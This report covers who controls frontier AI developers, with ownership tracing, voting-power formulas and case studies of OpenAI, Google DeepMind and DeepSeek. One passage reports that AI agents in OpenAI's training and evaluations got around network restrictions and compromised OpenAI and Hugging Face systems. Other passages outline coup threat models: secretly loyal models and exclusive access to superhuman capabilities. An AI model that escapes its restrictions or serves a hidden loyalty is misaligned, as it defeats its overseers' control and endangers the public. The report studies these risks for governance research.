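# Measuring Concentration of Control over Frontier AI Developers

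## What control over an AI developer means and why it is measured

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which Elon Musk merged into his rocket company SpaceX. A government could also set one up. Control over such a developer is the power to decide what it trains, what it releases and what it refuses to do. Measuring that control means finding out who holds it, how many people share it, and whether anyone could take it from them.

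Published statements of purpose do not answer those questions. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study of corporate structure at the leading AI companies, compares the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three companies promise to benefit humanity, but organisations that make the same promise can still differ in who decides what it requires and who can object.

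### Heads, controllers and the decisions that count

The head of a developer is the person who runs it day to day, usually a chief executive or, in a government programme, a director. The controller is the person or body that can appoint and remove a majority of the developer's governing body, which in a company is the board of directors. One person can hold both roles, but at Anthropic they are separate. Dario Amodei is chief executive, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The trust is therefore the controller, although Amodei and his six co-founders keep a narrow majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

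Formal control is the power that documents grant, while actual control is the power to get a decision carried out in practice. A body can have one without the other. OpenAI's board had formal control over the post of chief executive when it fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees then revolted, investors pressed hard, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. The board had the right to fire him but lacked the actual control to make its decision last.

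Gaps between legal authority and operational power are harder to see where nobody has forced a test. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has held 26% of the main company and the legal authority to appoint and remove its directors. In a May 2026 essay, *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, Whitehead argues that operational power nonetheless lies increasingly with the chief executive, Sam Altman, because many of the same people sit on both boards and many of them joined after his return. This overlap makes deference to Altman likely but does not prove it, since directors who joined after his return could still vote against him.

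Control also has to be control over something. Five decisions matter most at a frontier developer:

- Starting or stopping a training run. This settles what a model can do and, through the choice of data and training tasks, how it tends to behave.
- Releasing a model. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that a release comes at the end of potentially hundreds of smaller decisions, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Whoever takes those may have settled the release before anyone formally approves it.
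- Granting special access, which means letting some people use a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, that others cannot have. The beneficiaries might be outside evaluators, to whom Anthropic promised employee-level access in September 2026, or they might be the head's own circle.
- Changing the rules, both those for the organisation and those for its models. Microsoft AI, for instance, published a draft code in September 2026 under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Anyone able to amend such a code can also take that line out.
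- Appointing and removing the head. Since the head takes or delegates most of the other decisions, this one governs them indirectly.

Different people may hold different items on this list. For example, a board that can dismiss the chief executive may not hear about a training run until it has finished.

### Three levels of concentration

Control can concentrate among developers, over one developer, or inside it. Concentration among developers depends on how many organisations work at the frontier and how evenly capability and computing power are divided among them. Concentration over one developer depends on how many separate people or bodies have a say in choosing its governing body. Concentration inside a developer depends on how far its head and a small group control daily decisions and the use of the strongest models, and how much say committees, safety staff and other employees have.

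Concentration of control across developers and within each developer can move in opposite directions. Suppose five equally strong developers each have one owner who decides alone. No developer dominates, yet any of the five owners can act without asking anyone. If the five then merge into a single company and each owner gets a fifth of the votes, only one developer remains, but every decision needs the agreement of three owners. A competition authority would object to that merger, while someone worried about one person's unchecked judgement might welcome it.

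There is some reason to distinguish control over each developer from competition between developers. Whitehead describes founder-centred control at SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, so rivalry among the three companies does not by itself spread out control over any of them.

### How AI labour could replace cooperation

Disputes about control arise in every large company, but AI developers raise a special concern. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few people commanding AI labour could seize a state without the cooperation from others that this once required.

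Until now, seizing or keeping power has depended on other people's cooperation. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who follow the order, and a ruler who wants to stay in office needs officials, police and technicians who keep coming to work. Any of them can refuse, and anyone plotting to take power has to plan for that from the start. This dependence restrains leaders even where courts and constitutions are weak.

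If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers, officials and technicians at least as well as people can, a plotter who commanded the systems would no longer need the people. Their refusal to help would do little to stop the plotter.

Control over AI systems begins with the developer, whose staff choose how a model is trained, write its instructions and decide who may use it. Because every copy of the model inherits the same training, a few decisions in one organisation could determine the behaviour of an AI workforce the size of an army or a civil service. If so, a very small group, or even one person, could take power, including in an established democracy.

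Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to that outcome. Political or military leaders could replace human personnel with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. The leaders of an AI project could train a secret loyalty into systems that other institutions then deploy, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. A few senior people could keep superhuman AI abilities in hacking, weapons development, persuasion or strategy to themselves, and build up their power until they can strike. Each route depends on one of the five decisions: open loyalty on the rules for the models, secret loyalty on training, and exclusive use on special access.

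*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the danger of exclusive access in connection with Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model. It focuses on one pathway, in which someone with a large enough lead in hacking could disable some autonomous military systems and take over others during a constitutional crisis. Past coups have succeeded with few troops and good timing when the rest of the armed forces stayed out. This pathway requires armed forces to have widely deployed fully autonomous systems, so it describes a possible future.

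The general argument has three premises, which a critic can attack separately. AI systems must be able to replace the people whose refusal now matters, they must obey the plotters, and nobody else may have comparable systems with which to resist. An incident at OpenAI bears on the first two. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, agents in the company's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The incident lends some support to the premise that AI systems can carry out long operations without people, but counts against the premise that they will reliably obey those in charge. The third premise depends on concentration among developers, since a plotter with a long lead has less to fear from competitors.

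The argument holds even if no current head of a developer wants such power. Intentions are hard to observe, and a successor may have different ones, which is a reason to examine the arrangements that would restrain whoever holds the post.

### The case for control in few hands

There is a serious case for concentrated control. A company head who can halt a training run on her own authority can do so without first persuading shareholders who want the revenue. A controller whom nobody can outvote can turn down a takeover bid, a demand for faster growth or a politician's request. Whitehead criticises the founders but grants that their reasoning has some basis, since most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper, and short-term market pressure can hold back innovation.

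Anthropic's arrangements put part of this defence into practice. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, they insulate the company from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it regards as best for humanity. Once most of the co-founders have left, its board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a structure companies once favoured as protection against hostile takeovers. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to explain why that matters. He says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.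 A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer.

One person in sole charge has the advantage in speed only where safety requires positive action, such as withdrawing a model that customers already use. A stop is quicker when several people each have the power to order it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, before which the controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch.

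The argument about resisting pressure is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's 2023 crisis partly supports it, since a small board made a decision about the chief executive and then gave way to staff and investors whose power lay outside the board's formal rules. But insulation blocks good demands as well as bad ones. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly, and the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit. Having several people at the top also doesn't guarantee several opinions. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* predicts that Anthropic's seven founders, each worth about $20 billion after the listing, will stay in step with Amodei, and cites former employees who found it difficult to contradict the company's view on existential risk. The column bases its case on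 culture and incentives and doesn't report how the seven have voted.

A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that precautions against coups should also be judged by how they affect the risk of a takeover by AI systems. For someone who considers a human takeover only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, a measure that cuts the chance of human takeover by five percentage points does net harm if it adds more than half a point to the chance of AI takeover. The commenter thinks that extra alignment audits, which check whether a system has the aims its developers intended, would help with both risks, but suspects that some other measures would not.

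The number of people who control an AI developer does not by itself show how dangerous that control is. Control by a few people may protect a careful decision or a reckless one, and the danger depends largely on whether anyone can correct the people who made it.

### What existing measures cover

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a composite indicator of how power is shifting between the groups with a stake in AI. Kim and colleagues treat power as a relation between two actors and describe it along several dimensions. Bases are the resources an actor has, such as data or money, and means are the ways it can use them, such as passing a law. Scope is the range of the other actor's behaviour that it can affect, and degree is how much it can change the probability of a given action. The paper describes how to design the index but does not calculate scores.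 It recommends that experts decide on the indicators through the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.

The actors in Kim and colleagues' design are academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. A finding that the technology sector had gained power over government would look the same whether one person or ten thousand shareholders controlled each company. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a final version could split the sector into separate firms. That would show concentration among developers, but not who controls each one.

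*Who Can Say No?* goes inside the organisation. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as an effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action while there is still time, with accountability for failing to do so. They distinguish this institutional control from technical control, which concerns whether anyone can in fact monitor or shut down the system. They then put three questions to every developer, funder, regulator and user of frontier AI:

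1. Which people inside the organisation have the authority to refuse, and who is accountable for an approval?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What follows once AI systems build their successors too quickly for people to review the work?

An acceptable answer must contain a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or else admit that nobody has done so. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

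Their questions work well for a single training run or release. They are much less useful for establishing who chose the developer's head, who would choose the next one, and whether a rival could ever win the post. A developer could name a conscientious safety officer who has a tested way to stop a run or release, and still have a chief executive whom nobody can replace.

Political scientists have studied that problem in states. The Polity project, which Ted Robert Gurr began and the Center for Systemic Peace later continued, codes how countries choose their national leaders and what constrains those leaders in office. Its Polity5 edition covers independent states with at least half a million people, year by year from 1800 to 2018. Coders rate each feature of a political system on a short ordered scale with written definitions, so researchers can compare a monarchy of 1850 with a republic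 of 2010. The project's best-known product is a single score from −10 for the most autocratic systems to +10 for the most democratic. The analogy between states and companies is limited, since employees can resign and shareholders can sell their shares far more easily than citizens can emigrate.

### The control profile

No accepted index appears to score who controls a single frontier developer. This report assembled the control profile largely from established parts, and no institution has adopted or validated it. The profile gives four results for one developer: the effective number of controllers and three scores from 0 to 3. Together they cover the concentration of control over the developer and, through the position of its head, part of the concentration of control inside it. Measuring concentration among developers requires a separate count.

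The effective number of controllers starts from voting power, which is the chance that a holder's vote decides an outcome. If p₁ to pₙ are the holders' shares of the total voting power, then

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

One person who decides alone has a share of 1, so N = 1. For three holders with shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter, the squares add up to 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375, so N is 1/0.375, or about 2.7. Economists use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration. A holder's voting power can differ from their share of the votes. Under simple majority rule, a holder with 51% of the votes wins every time and so has all the power.

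The three scores describe the head's position.

| Score | Institutionalisation: can anyone overrule or remove the head? | Succession: how does a new head take over? | Contest: who can compete for control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody can | There is no rule | No contest is possible |
| 1 | A right exists, but the head controls it or defeated it | The incumbent or an inner circle designates the successor | A closed group chooses from within itself |
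| 2 | An independent right exists, untested | A written procedure exists that the incumbent does not control, unused | Outsiders decide part of the outcome |
| 3 | An independent right held when someone used it | Such a procedure has produced a successor | An open contest can unseat the incumbent |

The subjects of the three scores come from Polity, which has its own scales for the limits on a leader, the rules of succession and the openness of competition. The four levels and their wording are new, as is the rule that a right to remove the head, or a procedure for replacing one, gets the top score only after it has worked in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the same reasoning when they call an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact".

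Keeping the results separate preserves differences that the number of controllers alone would hide. For example, two developers may each have an effective number of 1. At one, the controller is a separate body that has dismissed a head and made the dismissal hold, so the institutionalisation score is 3. At the other, the head is the controller and nobody can overrule them, so the score is 0.

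## Tracing control to the people or bodies that hold it

Tracing control means starting at the developer and following the power to appoint directors upward until reaching a person or body that nobody else appoints. This takes four steps.

1. Identify the legal entity that trains the models. Gemini is a product and Google DeepMind is a division, and neither can sign a contract. Terms of service, stock-exchange filings and employment contracts usually give the company's name. If several companies in a group share the work, take the one whose board can order a training run to start or stop.
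2. List every right to appoint or remove that company's directors. These rights appear in certificates of incorporation, bylaws, shareholder agreements and trust deeds. For each one, note how many seats it covers, whether anyone else shares it, and what would bring it to an end.
3. Follow each right upward. If the holder is itself a company, repeat the second step for that company's directors.
4. Stop at a person, a state, or a self-appointing body, meaning one whose members choose their own successors.

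Some chains lead to a company with thousands of small shareholders and no large one. Its board normally proposes the next directors and the shareholders approve them, so the board can count as self-appointing until a group of shareholders organises against it.

### The ultimate-owner method

The third step has a long history in corporate finance. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1999) looked for the ultimate owners of large listed companies in 27 wealthy economies, to test economists' long-held view that modern corporations have scattered shareholders and powerful managers. They took the 20 most valuable listed companies in each economy, plus a sample of smaller ones, and looked for every shareholder with more than 10% of the votes. If such a shareholder was itself a company, they looked for its large shareholders in turn, and so on up the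 chain. They counted votes rather than rights to profit, and treated each family as a single holder.

Under the main definition in "Corporate Ownership Around the World", a company has an ultimate owner if someone's direct and indirect votes in it total more than 20%. A company with no such owner is "widely held". The paper uses 20% because that is usually enough for effective control. Most of the owners identified this way also took part in management. The paper also repeats the analysis with a cut-off of 10%, a stake that most countries require shareholders to disclose.

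In a chain of companies, every link has to pass the cut-off. Suppose company B has 23% of the votes in company A, and an individual has 19% of the votes in B. The individual's share of B is below the 20% cut-off, so the trace stops at B. Later researchers often state this idea as a weakest-link rule, which measures control through a chain by the smallest percentage in it.

In an invented example, Ada has 60% of the votes in Birch, a holding company. Birch has 30% of the votes in Cedar, a listed company, and Cedar has 70% of the votes in Delta, which trains AI models. The smallest voting share in the chain is 30%, so Ada is Delta's ultimate owner under both cut-offs. If each owner's share of capital equals its share of votes, Ada's claim on Delta's profits is only 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.126, or 12.6%.

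Suppose Birch then sells half of its Cedar shares, keeping 15%. The chain still reaches Ada under the 10% cut-off, but it stops at Cedar under the 20% cut-off. If nobody else has a large stake in Cedar, Delta is then classified as the subsidiary of a widely held company. Yet Ada may have as much control as before, because 15% can be enough to win shareholder votes when the other holders are small and rarely vote.

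La Porta and colleagues give a real example of the kind of case that the 20% cut-off misses. Peter Munk founded the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold and was its chairman and chief executive. He had 79.7% of the votes in a holding company, Horsham, which had 16.3% of the votes in Barrick. They write that Munk evidently controlled Barrick, yet it counts as widely held under their main definition. He had 7.3% of Horsham's capital, so his interest in Barrick through Horsham was only about 1.2%.

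The 10% cut-off catches Munk but can overstate control. A holder with 11% controls very little if the remaining shareholders are organised and disagree. The cut-off also has a large effect on the overall results. Among the largest companies, 36% were widely held under the 20% definition and 24% under the 10% definition, so lowering the cut-off reclassified a third of the widely held companies as having a controlling owner.

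Neither cut-off measures how power divides among several large holders. La Porta and colleagues counted only the largest owner because measuring that division requires a model of how large shareholders interact. In *Corporate Control around the World*, Aminadav and Papaioannou (2016) later traced owners of more than 40,000 listed companies and calculated each shareholder's voting power.

### Why shares alone mislead

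The ultimate-owner method was designed to study listed companies, most of which elect directors by shareholder vote. Many AI developers are private and some have unusual charters, so tracing only shareholdings can identify the wrong person or body as the one in control.

The simplest reason is a separate right to appoint directors. If Delta's charter lets a foundation with no shares choose four of Delta's seven directors, the foundation controls Delta, even though every percentage in Ada's chain stays the same. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has such a right. According to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, the right comes from a special class of shares with no economic value.

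Special share classes can also partly separate votes from capital. In the 1990s, the Swedish engineering company ABB had some shares with one vote each and others with a tenth of a vote. La Porta and colleagues calculated that a buyer could get 20% of the votes with 4.46% of the capital.

Contracts can give an outsider a veto over some decisions, such as a merger or a new issue of shares. The veto holder can block these decisions but cannot appoint the people who make them, so analysts should record the veto alongside the chain of control rather than as a link in it.

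Dependence on one supplier of computing or money is harder to trace, because it may not appear in any governance document. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes the technology companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as huge but not controlling. A shareholding can reveal little about such dependence, as OpenAI's funding in early 2026 shows. *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. The round grew to $122 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion. Amazon's commitment would therefore buy just under 6% of OpenAI, well below either cut-off. Yet Amazon sells cloud computing and Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, and a refusal to supply could harm a company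 that relied on either more than a lost shareholder vote would.

A developer's dependence on a supplier of computing or cash belongs under actual control. The degree of dependence is determined by what share the supplier provides, how long it would take to replace, and whether it can end the contract early. A supplier that provides 80% of the computing and can leave at a month's notice has strong bargaining power, though it still can't dismiss the chief executive.

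### Types of holder

La Porta and colleagues sorted ultimate owners into five types: a family or individual, the state, a widely held financial institution, a widely held corporation, and a miscellaneous group that included voting trusts and cooperatives. The list below adapts these types to AI developers. It separates a single founder from a group of founders and gives foundations and trusts their own type.

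| Type of holder | Where the trace stops | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One founder | The founder | Whether partners or investors have vetoes | Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek |
| Founder group | The founders together | Whether anything binds them to vote together | Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet |
| Parent company | Higher up, at whoever controls the parent | Who elects the parent's board | Alphabet, over Google DeepMind |
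| Foundation or trust | Its board or trustees, if they choose their own successors | What could end its right to appoint | OpenAI Foundation |
| Dispersed owners | The company's own board | Whether shareholders have ever defeated the board | Microsoft, over Microsoft AI |
| State | The office or body that appoints the head | Who can overrule that office | A government AI programme |

The row for dispersed owners involves a judgement about subsidiaries of widely held companies. La Porta and colleagues note that such a subsidiary can be classed as widely held itself, because the parent's managers answer to no ultimate owner, or as controlled by those managers. The second reading is more useful for an AI developer, since somebody at the parent still decides whether to release a model.

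### OpenAI after October 2025

OpenAI operates through OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and its subsidiaries. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the Group at the October 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation held 26%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Applying the 20% cut-off to these stakes and choosing the largest holder would identify Microsoft as the owner.

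The right to appoint directors comes with a special share class, Class N common stock, which the Foundation holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps those shares, and it can also remove directors. The Foundation is a charity without shareholders, and its board fills its own seats, so the trace ends with that board as the controller.

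The Foundation's Class N shares let it appoint the board regardless of the size or value of its other holdings. Its 26% stake has probably shrunk. The March 2026 round added $122 billion to a company worth $730 billion, so the new shares made up about 14% of the enlarged company. A holder that bought none of them would have gone from 26% to about 22%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that OpenAI closed the first part of a further round in November. That would take off only another fifth of a percentage point. These estimates ignore shares issued to staff and any extra shares the Foundation may have received. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to further shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its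 equity at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to shares at $26.8 billion.

The Foundation's power to remove directors is not exclusive. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, explains in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote, the October 2025 stakes give these other shareholders 74% of the votes, and without the Foundation's support they would need nine-tenths of those to reach two-thirds of the total. They could not succeed without Microsoft, because the rest hold at most 47%. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements. The coalition worries that investors could still use the threat of removal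 against directors who put the mission ahead of profit.

#### The conditions set by two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, and both negotiated conditions before they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, lists continued control by the non-profit among the commitments that Delaware's Kathleen Jennings secured. The California memorandum explains how that control is meant to work:

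- The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, to sell the company or its material assets, to issue more Class N shares, and, with an exception for some acquisitions, to create other shares that can vote for directors.
- A safety and security committee of the Foundation's board has a contractual right of approval over the Group's safety decisions and can halt the release of a model. Its chair may not be a director of the Group.
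- On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, or a cut in the rights of the Class N shares.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must stay off the Group's board.

These conditions make the Foundation's position hard for others to weaken, but the Foundation can give it up, because the memorandum leaves any decision to relinquish the Class N shares to the Foundation's board. The attorneys general can go to court if the company breaks its commitments or the charity's directors neglect their duties. The attorneys general cannot appoint directors, so they are a check on the Foundation but do not control it.

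Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The coalition adds that OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security decision, which makes the reach of the veto uncertain.

#### Two boards with mostly the same members

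In mid-2026 the OpenAI Foundation had eight directors, including Sam Altman, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. In July, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its own board and made him a non-voting observer on the Group's. If no directors left, the Foundation then had eleven directors and the Group nine, and all nine Group directors also sat on the Foundation's board.

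Christiano joined the Foundation's board about a month before the deadline, becoming its second director who is not on the Group's board. Under the memorandum, though, a "current" Foundation director is to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano.

Because of the overlap, most of the people who can dismiss the Group's directors are those directors themselves. Six votes make a majority of eleven, and nine of the eleven would be deciding on their own seats or those of close colleagues. La Porta and colleagues found a similar loop in Germany, where the insurers Allianz and Munich Reinsurance each held 25% of the other. They could not determine which insurer controlled the other and, with some hesitation, classed Allianz as widely held. At OpenAI, the legal direction of control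 is clear because the Foundation appoints the Group's board and the Group has no matching right over the Foundation.

Not For Private Gain nonetheless argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them means little. It also points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI defends the shared membership as a way to avoid fragmented governance. The directors' votes are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate. Altman's dismissal in 2023 shows only that directors who serve alongside the chief executive do not always defer to him.

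A stock-market listing could reopen the question of who controls OpenAI. The company delayed its plans for one in 2026, and the coalition Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N rights would survive a listing. Until September, the coalition knew of no amendment to OpenAI Group's charter since the restructuring.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a division of a larger company, so tracing control over it starts inside that company. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. Demis Hassabis runs the combined division and reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent, Alphabet. The division has a British subsidiary with its own directors, but Alphabet, the subsidiary's ultimate parent, can replace them. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had turned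 down DeepMind's long-standing request for a more independent legal structure, which suggests that the parent used its authority in practice.

Alphabet's board is therefore the governing body that matters, and shareholders elect it. Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten, and Class C shares have none. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 listed about 5.8 billion Class A, 0.86 billion Class B and 5.5 billion Class C shares, and the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held roughly 87% of Class B.

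Alphabet's Class B shares carry 8.6 billion of the company's 14.4 billion votes. The two founders hold 87% of the Class B shares, which gives them about 7.5 billion votes, or 52% of the total. Their Class B shares make up only about 6% of all Alphabet shares. A list of Alphabet's largest investors by value could therefore put index-fund managers near the top, even though the founders can elect the whole board if they vote together.

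Page and Brin each have about a quarter of the votes, with Page slightly ahead. Both pass the 20% cut-off, but the ultimate-owner method takes only the largest holder, so it would name Page alone. Yet he could not elect any director if all the other shareholders voted against him. La Porta and colleagues assume that family members vote together, but Page and Brin are not related, and their shared history is weaker evidence of joint voting than a contract would be. The trace should end at the two of them as a founder group, with a note that they control a majority only as long as they agree.

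Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019 but remained directors. They can change who sits on the board, the board can replace Pichai, and Pichai can replace Hassabis. This gives the founders formal control, but it does not show that they take part in decisions about particular models. Hassabis, Pichai and the people around them probably hold much of the actual control over training and release.

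### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer based in Hangzhou, is a private company and does not have to publish an annual filing like Alphabet's. The evidence about who controls it comes from China's public company registry and from journalists who have read it. The registry lists a company's shareholders, its registered capital and its legal representative, the person who can sign on its behalf. It does not usually include private agreements between shareholders.

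Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. According to reports based on company records, he held about 84% of DeepSeek in 2024 through two intermediate entities. Many press accounts instead call DeepSeek a High-Flyer company, which suggests that it is a subsidiary of the fund. Both accounts point to Liang, but the difference would matter if he ever lost control of the fund, because he would keep control of DeepSeek only if he held it personally.

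When an intermediate entity is a limited partnership, a common vehicle for shareholdings in China, the partners' percentage contributions don't show who controls it. A limited partner can contribute 99% of the money and have no part in running the partnership, while a general partner with 1% manages it and decides how it votes its shares. If a registry lists a partnership as DeepSeek's main shareholder, tracing control therefore requires identifying the general partner.

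The 84% may also be out of date. Nairametrics reported that in October 2026 DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion funding round. If votes are proportional to capital and Liang buys no new shares, he would keep 84% × (1 − d) of the votes, where d is the new investors' share of the enlarged company. He would fall below half only if d exceeded about 40%. But if d exceeded about 21%, he would fall below the two-thirds of votes that Chinese company law requires to amend a company's articles or approve a merger. Investors with a much smaller stake could also negotiate vetoes or board seats, and these would not appear on the shareholder list.

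At most, this evidence shows that Liang was the controller in 2024 and probably still was in late 2026. A careful trace dates each link and grades the evidence for it. A link is documented if it rests on a charter or registry extract, reported if it rests on press coverage, and inferred if it rests on reasoning such as the dilution estimate. On that scale, the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors is documented, and Liang's 84% is reported.

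### Common errors and how to spot them

The easiest mistake to make is stopping at a holding company. A trace of Google DeepMind that ends at Alphabet, or one of DeepSeek that ends at a partnership in the registry, is accurate but incomplete. A trace has stopped too early if somebody else can replace the directors or managers of the last organisation in the chain.

Treating economic stakes as control leads to the claim that Microsoft is OpenAI's principal owner and therefore controls it. A list of percentages that adds up to 100 but omits share classes and appointment rights is a sign of this mistake. Such a list would leave out Anthropic's trust.

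A related mistake is to multiply the percentages along a chain and present the product as control. In the invented example, this gives Ada 12.6% of Delta, which is her share of the profits, and makes her look like a minor investor. If a figure for control is smaller than every percentage in the chain, somebody probably multiplied them instead of taking the smallest one.

Other errors come from paraphrase. According to Delaware's announcement, OpenAI's non-profit has the sole power to appoint directors "as well as the power to remove" them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes this as the sole power to appoint and remove, which rules out removal by a two-thirds shareholder vote. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit, but the Foundation's own notice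 made him only an observer at the company. The Axios version would give the company ten directors instead of nine and eliminate the second director whom the attorneys general had asked for. A mismatch in the number of directors between two accounts is a good reason to check the original document.

A trace based on old documents can be wrong even if the documents were once accurate. OpenAI's page on its structure gave shareholdings as of October 2025, and in June 2026 its list of directors had three fewer names than the September total. Anyone who copied both into a trace in autumn 2026 would have overstated the Foundation's probable stake by about four percentage points and left out Vélez, Vince and Christiano.

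## Calculating how much power the votes give

Tracing produces one or more names and a list of rights. To calculate how much power those rights give, we convert shares to votes, then votes to the chance of deciding an outcome. Either conversion can greatly change the result. For example, Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly a seventh of Meta but has about three-fifths of its votes, enough to win every ordinary shareholder vote.

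### From shares to votes

Many technology companies have issued one class of shares with one vote each and another with ten. Suppose a company has A one-vote shares and B ten-vote shares, and a holder owns a of the first and b of the second. Then

vote share = (10b + a) / (10B + A).

If every share has the same claim on profits, the holder's economic stake is (b + a) / (B + A). Subtracting this stake from the holder's share of the votes gives the amount by which their voting share exceeds their economic stake.

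Suppose a company has 900 one-vote shares and 100 ten-vote shares. A founder with 10 of the one-vote shares and 95 of the ten-vote shares has 960 of the 1,900 votes, or 50.5%. The founder owns 105 of the 1,000 shares, or 10.5%, so the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the stock is 40 percentage points.

Each ten-vote share carries a larger part of the total vote when such shares are scarce. If they make up a fraction s of all shares and the rest have one vote each, then each 1% of the company held in ten-vote shares brings 10 / (1 + 9s) per cent of the votes. This is close to 10% when s is tiny and falls to 1.8% when half of all shares have ten votes. Someone who owns all the ten-vote shares has a majority of the votes if s is more than 1/11, or about 9% of the company. Alphabet's founders need an even smaller stake for a majority, because a third class of its shares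 has no votes.

Meta has a simple two-class share structure. In spring 2025 it had about 2.18 billion one-vote shares and 0.34 billion ten-vote shares, and Zuckerberg held nearly all of the ten-vote shares. The formula gives him 3.4 / (3.4 + 2.18), or about 61% of the votes, which matches the figure in Meta's proxy statement for its 2025 annual meeting. His economic stake was about 13.5%, more than 47 points lower.

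The formula fails when a class of shares has a separate right to elect some directors, whatever its share of the general vote, as at SpaceX and Anthropic. It also fails when a charter fixes a holder's percentage of the votes regardless of the number of shares held, as at Anthropic.

### Why 50.1% of the votes is all of the power

Someone with 50.1% of the votes wins every simple-majority decision and so has all of the power. The other 49.9% cannot change a result, whether it belongs to one rival or to a million small investors.

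How much power a block of votes gives depends on the majority a decision requires. If a charter requires two-thirds of the votes for some change, a holder of 50.1% can block the change but needs other shareholders' votes to pass it. Zuckerberg's 61% also falls short of two-thirds. Analysts should therefore find out what majority each kind of decision requires before they calculate anyone's power.

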